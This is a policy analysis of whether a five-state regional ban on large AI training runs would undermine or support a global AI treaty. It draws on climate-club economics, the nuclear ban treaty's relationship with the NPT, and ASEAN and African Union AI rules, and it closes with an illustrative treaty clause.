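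Governments have a mixed record of resisting US pressure. Canada cancelled its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Semafor's *US 'disappointed' with EU over Big Tech treatment* (2025) reported that European officials defended their enforcement but also pointed out that they had begun to delay or ease some rules. Yet the regulation that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems also added two new bans. Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026) reported that EU leaders were open to a fight with Trump over a digital tax in late November 2026.

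The EU can withstand such a fight more easily than five small states could. It has a large market, and since December 2023 a law has allowed it to answer economic coercion with tariffs, limits on services and other measures. If the five wanted similar protection, they could promise in their regional agreement to respond together when another country punished any one of them for the ban.

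## Whether regional bans weaken or strengthen global rules

Even if the five states can withstand foreign pressure, their ban could weaken a global treaty or make it harder to conclude. Critics call this fragmentation, a word that covers several problems. A stricter limit by itself causes only the mildest of them. Separate definitions, inspectors and institutions cause the more serious ones, and a region can avoid most of these.

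The closest precedent is the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which is stricter than the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The newer treaty hasn't visibly damaged the NPT, but it also hasn't led any nuclear-armed state to disarm.

### Four kinds of fragmentation

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines fragmentation as a patchwork of international institutions that cover the same subject but differ in scope, membership and often rules. At least four situations fit that definition.

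| Kind of fragmentation | Example | Does a regional limit of 10²⁶ operations cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different levels of strictness | Police may use live face recognition in one country but not in the next | Yes, that is its purpose |
| Conflicting duties | One treaty requires developers to send training records to foreign inspectors, and another forbids it | No, because a developer that stays below 10²⁶ obeys both limits |
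| Gaps | One treaty covers companies, another covers universities, and neither covers armies | No, because the global limit still applies wherever it did before |
| Rival forums | Two agencies certify models, and developers apply to the more lenient one | Only if the five create an agency that competes with a global one |

Conflicts tend to arise between treaties with different aims, not between strict and lenient versions of the same rule. Cihon and colleagues give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons because they spare the ozone layer. But hydrofluorocarbons are also potent greenhouse gases, which climate treaties try to reduce. Governments took almost three decades to amend the protocol to resolve this conflict.

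Rival forums mostly benefit powerful states. When developing countries wanted the UN's trade and development body to deal with patents and copyright, rich countries moved the subject to a specialised agency and later to the WTO. Five small states could hardly do the same with AI. But if they set up their own AI court, a larger state might cite it as a reason to ignore the global one.

### What a regional ban could cost the global treaty

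A small foreign ministry may have only two or three people for all its technology and arms control talks, and they can't attend two negotiations at once. Cihon and colleagues point out that duplicate meetings and reports are a particular burden for poorer states and civil society groups. But global talks often leave diplomats with time to spare. For example, the experts on autonomous weapons will meet for only ten days in 2027.

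Smaller groups can also reach agreement sooner. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%, whereas 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38% in the trade round that began in 1986. The comparison exaggerates the effect of group size, because the later round also covered services and patents. Regional treaties can also be slow, as with Africa's nuclear-weapon-free zone, which took 13 years to enter into force.

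A more worrying possibility is that the strictest states, once they have their own ban, stop pressing for a better global treaty. This could well happen with police face recognition, because a ban at home solves most of the region's problem. It is much less likely with superintelligence, because a ban at home doesn't solve most of that problem. The other parties might still try to satisfy these states with a savings clause instead of a lower global limit, so the five should ask for both.

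Bans can also deepen the division between governments that join them and governments that refuse, because both sides must defend their choice and would be embarrassed by a compromise. But the division usually exists already. Russia and the United States resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons in 2026, even though no rival treaty existed.

For companies, the main cost comes from having to take a different test in each region. Suppose six regions each require a separate safety evaluation that costs $2 million. A developer that spends $650 million on chips for one training run can easily afford the $12 million total, but a start-up with a budget of $20 million can't. The six regions could keep their different limits and remove most of the cost by agreeing on one test.

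### What the global treaty could gain

Governments don't yet know how reliably inspectors can measure the computation used to develop a model. The five countries could test inspection methods at home, where a mistake would affect only them rather than 150 countries. Some scholars favour such "polycentric" governance, in which many institutions experiment and learn from one another.

Regional inspectors can later become part of a global system. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil created a joint agency in which experts from each country inspect the other's nuclear plants. It now works alongside the IAEA, which still reaches its own conclusions. But both countries had serious nuclear programmes to inspect. If large developers avoided the five because of the ban, inspectors there would see few large training runs and learn little about how to inspect a hostile laboratory.

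Regional bans may also make a wider ban seem normal. By March 2026, 74 states had ratified the nuclear ban treaty, according to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), and more than 60 of them are in regions that already had a nuclear-weapon-free zone. But most of these governments opposed nuclear weapons before they joined any zone, so the figure doesn't prove that regional bans persuaded any of them.

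The last claim is that a ban gives outsiders a reason to join. Economists have studied this question for climate treaties and concluded that it usually doesn't, unless outsiders are penalized for staying out.

### Why voluntary agreements stay small or shallow

No world government exists to force states to keep an environmental treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must be better off inside it than outside. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, examined such treaties with two mathematical models. When many countries shared the resource, the treaties in both models achieved little more than the countries would have achieved separately.

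The reason is free-riding, or benefiting from other countries' efforts without contributing. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) starts with countries that act alone, each setting a carbon price equal to the harm it suffers from a tonne of its own emissions. In the simplest version of the model, that harm is the worldwide harm multiplied by the country's share of the world economy. If a tonne does $25 of harm worldwide, a country with a tenth of the world economy sets a price of $2.50. With countries' actual sizes, the world average price is about 12% of the efficient price.

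Countries can do better by acting as a group, but large groups break up. Suppose ten identical countries each gain 1 from every unit of pollution that any of them cuts, and cutting *a* units costs a country *a*²/2. A country on its own cuts one unit, because any further cut costs it more than it gains. In a group of *m* countries, members also count the benefit to one another, so each cuts *m* units. The table leaves out cuts by countries that were never in the group, since these stay the same whatever the members do.

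| Members in the group | Each member's net gain if all stay | A member's net gain if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

In a group of four, each country cuts 4 units. It gains 16 from the total cut and pays 8 for its own, a net gain of 8. If one country leaves, it cuts only 1 unit and the other three cut 3 each. The country that left then gains 10 and pays 0.5, a net gain of 9.5, so it does better outside the group. Only groups of two or three are stable, as Nordhaus also found for identical countries. A larger group needs an agreement that requires little of its members.

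Under this theory, a strict regional ban alongside a lenient global treaty would be the normal outcome. Many states accept shallow commitments but only a few accept deep ones, so a treaty that is both broad and strict is rare. Cihon and colleagues describe the same trade-off between breadth and depth. Their example is the 2015 Paris climate agreement, which negotiators weakened so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, though the country later withdrew.

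A single superintelligence project could be enough to cause a disaster, whereas one country's refusal to cut pollution matters only a little because other countries' cuts still add up. A government that believes this has less reason to free-ride, but the agreement can fail for everyone if even one government capable of building superintelligence does not believe it.

### Clubs that penalise outsiders

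Nordhaus's solution is a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated 15 countries and regions with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0% to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all possible gains from cooperation, and at $50, a 5% tariff achieved nearly all of them.

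In one of his examples, the United States is deciding whether to join when all other rich countries have joined and the carbon price is $25. Joining leaves it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off with a 4% tariff, because it avoids the tariff on its own exports and gains from charging it to the remaining outsiders.

With a target carbon price of $100, some countries stayed out of the club even when the tariff was 10%. At medium tariffs, the average world carbon price was lower than with a $50 target, because most countries preferred to pay the tariff. Very strict AI bans could fail in the same way. A club with a limit of 10²⁶ operations might prevent fewer dangerous training runs than one with a limit of 10²⁷, if the stricter rule kept the main AI powers out.

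Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, which is hard to believe after the American threats over Europe's digital rules. He would amend trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) agrees that a treaty must enforce participation, but warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Also, few exporters would notice a tariff imposed by a club of five small states.

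Barrett prefers to split the climate problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases. For AI, that could mean separate agreements on training, sales and weapons. A state that refused to limit its army's use of AI could still accept limits on its companies.

*Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) models the situation closest to that of the five states. A first tier of countries sets a high carbon price, and countries in a second tier must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average or face tariffs. This gives first-tier countries a reason to raise their own price further, because each increase also raises the price in the second tier. Countries in the model achieve four and a half times as much abatement as they do without coordination.

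An AI treaty could link its limits in the same way, for example by fixing the global limit at ten times the regional one. If the five states lowered their limit from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the global limit would fall from 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁶. But the stable first tier in Iverson's model consists of the United States and the EU. The other 145 parties would be very unlikely to let five small states set a limit for them.

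### One institution or several

Cihon and colleagues compare a single global AI institution with several smaller ones. A single institution costs less to run and has more power. The WTO, for example, is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. However, a single institution is slow to create and hard to reform, and it gives companies one place to lobby. A badly designed one could block better efforts, which Cihon and colleagues call "a fate worse than fragmentation".

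A regional ban provides some protection against that. If the global institution failed, or its leading members loosened the limits, the five would still have their own rules and inspectors, but these would cover only what happens inside the region.

The paper dates from 2020, long before any government considered limits on training, and it correctly predicted that fragmentation would persist. It advised governments to monitor whether institutions contradict one another, whether they cooperate and whether they fill gaps. The same questions are worth asking about a regional ban after it takes effect.

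### The nuclear ban treaty beside the NPT

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a good test of how stricter bans affect global rules, because a group of states wrote it to go further than an existing global treaty, against the wishes of that treaty's most powerful parties. It isn't a regional ban, since it is open to all states. In July 2017, 122 states voted for it, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, and it forbids its parties to possess, use, threaten to use or host nuclear weapons, or to help anyone else do so.

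#### The charge and the answer

In October 2018 the five nuclear powers in the NPT jointly declared that they would never sign the new treaty. According to TASS's *Russia, UK, China, US, France won’t sign Treaty*, they said the new treaty contradicts and risks undermining the NPT, and is "creating divisions" that could make disarmament harder. They also denied that it contributes to customary international law.

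Supporters answer that the ban carries out Article VI of the NPT, in which all parties promise to negotiate on disarmament. The European Leadership Network's *Why the NPT and TPNW must work together to prevent nuclear insecurity* describes this reading. The supporters are largely right in law, because a state without nuclear weapons can obey both treaties and the NPT doesn't require the five powers to keep theirs.

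Critics also attacked the ban treaty's inspection rules. Article 3 requires parties to have a comprehensive IAEA inspection agreement, but not the stricter Additional Protocol. SIPRI's *The NPT and the TPNW* replies that the NPT doesn't specify any inspection standard, and that the ban treaty forbids parties to downgrade their existing arrangements.

The reply is good but incomplete. Article 3 protects the obligations in force when the treaty takes effect. It doesn't clearly stop a party from adopting the Additional Protocol later and then dropping it.

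#### The clause on other agreements

The first draft of the ban treaty stated that it did not affect the parties' "rights and obligations" under the NPT. *The Relationship of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, a legal commentary, explains why the word "rights" was dangerous. A nuclear power might have joined the ban and claimed that the NPT entitled it to keep its weapons.

Negotiators therefore rewrote the clause. The final Article 18 preserves only the parties' obligations under existing agreements, and only where these are "consistent with the Treaty". Singapore called the wording ambiguous. Chatham House mentions a suggestion that the clause might let parties choose to forgo other obligations, and notes that this has been rebutted in detail. According to the legal commentary, a less restrictive treaty can't excuse a party from the ban. The NPT's duties on states without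 nuclear weapons are consistent with the ban, so they remain in force.

The five could make the same drafting mistake. If their regional agreement preserved all "rights" under the global AI treaty, one of them might later claim a right to train models with up to 10²⁷ operations. The agreement should preserve only their obligations under the global treaty.

#### The record since 2021

Membership of the ban treaty grew quickly and then slowed. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* lists 51 parties at the end of 2020. Another 17 joined in 2021 and 2022, but only six joined from 2023 to 2025. Tonga became the 75th in 2026. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined. Governments that rely on nuclear weapons for protection have mostly moved away from the treaty since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

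The NPT has had serious trouble in the same period, but mostly because of other disputes. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the May 2026 conference deadlocked over Iran, and that the 2015 and 2022 conferences each failed over a single regional issue. The 2015 conference failed two years before the ban treaty existed, and in 2022 Russia objected to a passage on Ukrainian nuclear plants.

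The 2015 dispute over a proposed Middle East zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction does support one criticism of regional bans. Arab states wanted a firm date for a conference on the zone, and the United States, Britain and Canada refused. Disagreement over a regional ban that had not yet been agreed thus helped to block a global document. The lesson for AI is that the adoption of a global text should not depend on whether a particular region gets its ban.

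The ban's supporters have tried to keep the two treaties compatible. Ireland and Thailand have led work on how they can complement each other, according to a United Nations transcript of a meeting of the parties. None of the ban's parties has left the NPT. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to eliminate nuclear weapons* says that a failed NPT conference reinforced the case for the ban.

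The parties to the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference in New York, which ended on 4 December 2026. They rejected nuclear deterrence and called on all other states to join, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also expressed alarm that states were relying more on nuclear weapons and modernising their arsenals, which gives little reason to think the ban has restrained states outside it.

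The practical results were more modest. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the parties agreed on an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but not on how to fund it long term. The NPT contains no duty to help these victims, so the stricter treaty is filling an existing gap.

### Regional AI rules in South-east Asia and Africa

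Outside Europe, regional bodies have written a good deal about AI but prohibited almost nothing. ASEAN published a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024 and added guidance on generative AI a year later. Both are voluntary. They recommend principles such as transparency, fairness and human oversight, and explain how companies can assess risks.

ASEAN has also been negotiating a binding agreement on the digital economy, which ministers said in October 2025 was largely finished. Its published outline treats AI as a subject for cooperation, not prohibition. Individual members can go further. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, prohibits some harmful uses, but only in Vietnam.

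ASEAN would find it difficult to ban large training runs because it decides by consensus and several members want the data centres that a ban might drive away.

The African Union's ministers endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. It encourages member states to develop skills, data, computing and national laws, and to manage the risks of AI. Like the ASEAN guide, it does not create legal duties or ban any AI systems.

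Africa has one relevant binding rule, in an older treaty that hardly mentions AI. The African Union's convention on cyber security and personal data, adopted in Malabo in 2014, bars decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person if they are based solely on automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of that person. A bank could break this rule by letting software alone judge a customer's reliability and refuse a loan.

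The convention entered into force in June 2023, after 15 of the union's 55 members had ratified it. It therefore still does not bind banks in most African countries, and the banks it does bind can probably comply by having an employee make the final decision.

Neither region's rules are much evidence of whether stricter bans weaken a global treaty, because voluntary guidance can't conflict with one. Both could still be a starting point for regional bans. African states, for example, could agree to a common ban on some use of AI by adding a protocol to the Malabo convention. The convention itself took nine years to enter into force, which suggests that they should start early.

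### Treaty terms that would keep the two compatible

A global AI treaty could prevent most of the harmful kinds of fragmentation with a few paragraphs. The following illustrative clause doesn't come from any actual draft.

> *Illustrative clause on stricter rules.* (1) The limits in this treaty are minimum restrictions. Parties may, alone or in groups, prohibit the training, sale or use of AI systems in their own territories even where this treaty permits it. (2) Parties that agree on a stricter rule shall send its text to all other parties at least 90 days before it takes effect. In an emergency, they may send it on the day it takes effect. (3) Where Annex A defines a term or a method of measurement, stricter rules shall use it. (4) Each party shall accept the results of inspections by any inspectorate that meets the standards in Annex B, unless it presents specific evidence of error. (5)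 The parties shall review the limits every two years. They shall consider adopting any stricter limit that at least 15 parties have applied for two years. They may tighten a limit by a three-quarters vote, which binds all parties, and may loosen one only by consensus.

Paragraph 1 makes clear that regional rules can be stricter than the global limit. It covers sale and use as well as training, so an exporter couldn't use the AI treaty to challenge a ban on its product, though it could still go to the WTO. The paragraph applies only to what the five do "in their own territories", so they couldn't use it to justify blocking a neighbour's chips.

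Paragraph 2's notice requirement prevents surprises and settles the argument over whether a stricter agreement requires notice under general treaty law. It also gives other governments time to find unintended conflicts.

Shared definitions keep two limits from being measured differently. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 5 × 10²⁵ to generate the data it learns from. The total is 1.3 × 10²⁶, but the run breaks the five's limit only if the rule counts the operations used to generate the data. With one counting method, the developer would know before starting whether the run was allowed. Paragraph 3 applies only where the annex has a definition, because otherwise a region couldn't ban a new kind of system until the whole world had agreed on how to define it.

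Paragraph 4 saves developers from repeated inspections and removes the reward for choosing a lenient inspectorate, since every inspectorate must meet the same standards. It needs the exception for evidence of error because otherwise a careless or corrupt inspectorate could clear a dangerous training run for all 150 parties.

The review in paragraph 5 keeps the global limit from becoming obsolete while the five strictest states move ahead alone. Those states couldn't trigger the review by themselves. They would have to persuade ten more parties to adopt their limit, which gives them a reason to keep negotiating.

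Large countries would resist the voting rule most. Amendments to the nuclear ban treaty bind only the states that ratify them, so some parties can stay at the old level indefinitely. The Montreal Protocol lets its parties tighten controls on chemicals it already covers, by a two-thirds vote if necessary, and the result binds all parties. Under a three-quarters rule with 150 parties, 113 could outvote the United States and China together. Both would probably demand a veto. If the other parties had to grant one to get them to join, stricter states could move ahead without their consent only through regional bans.
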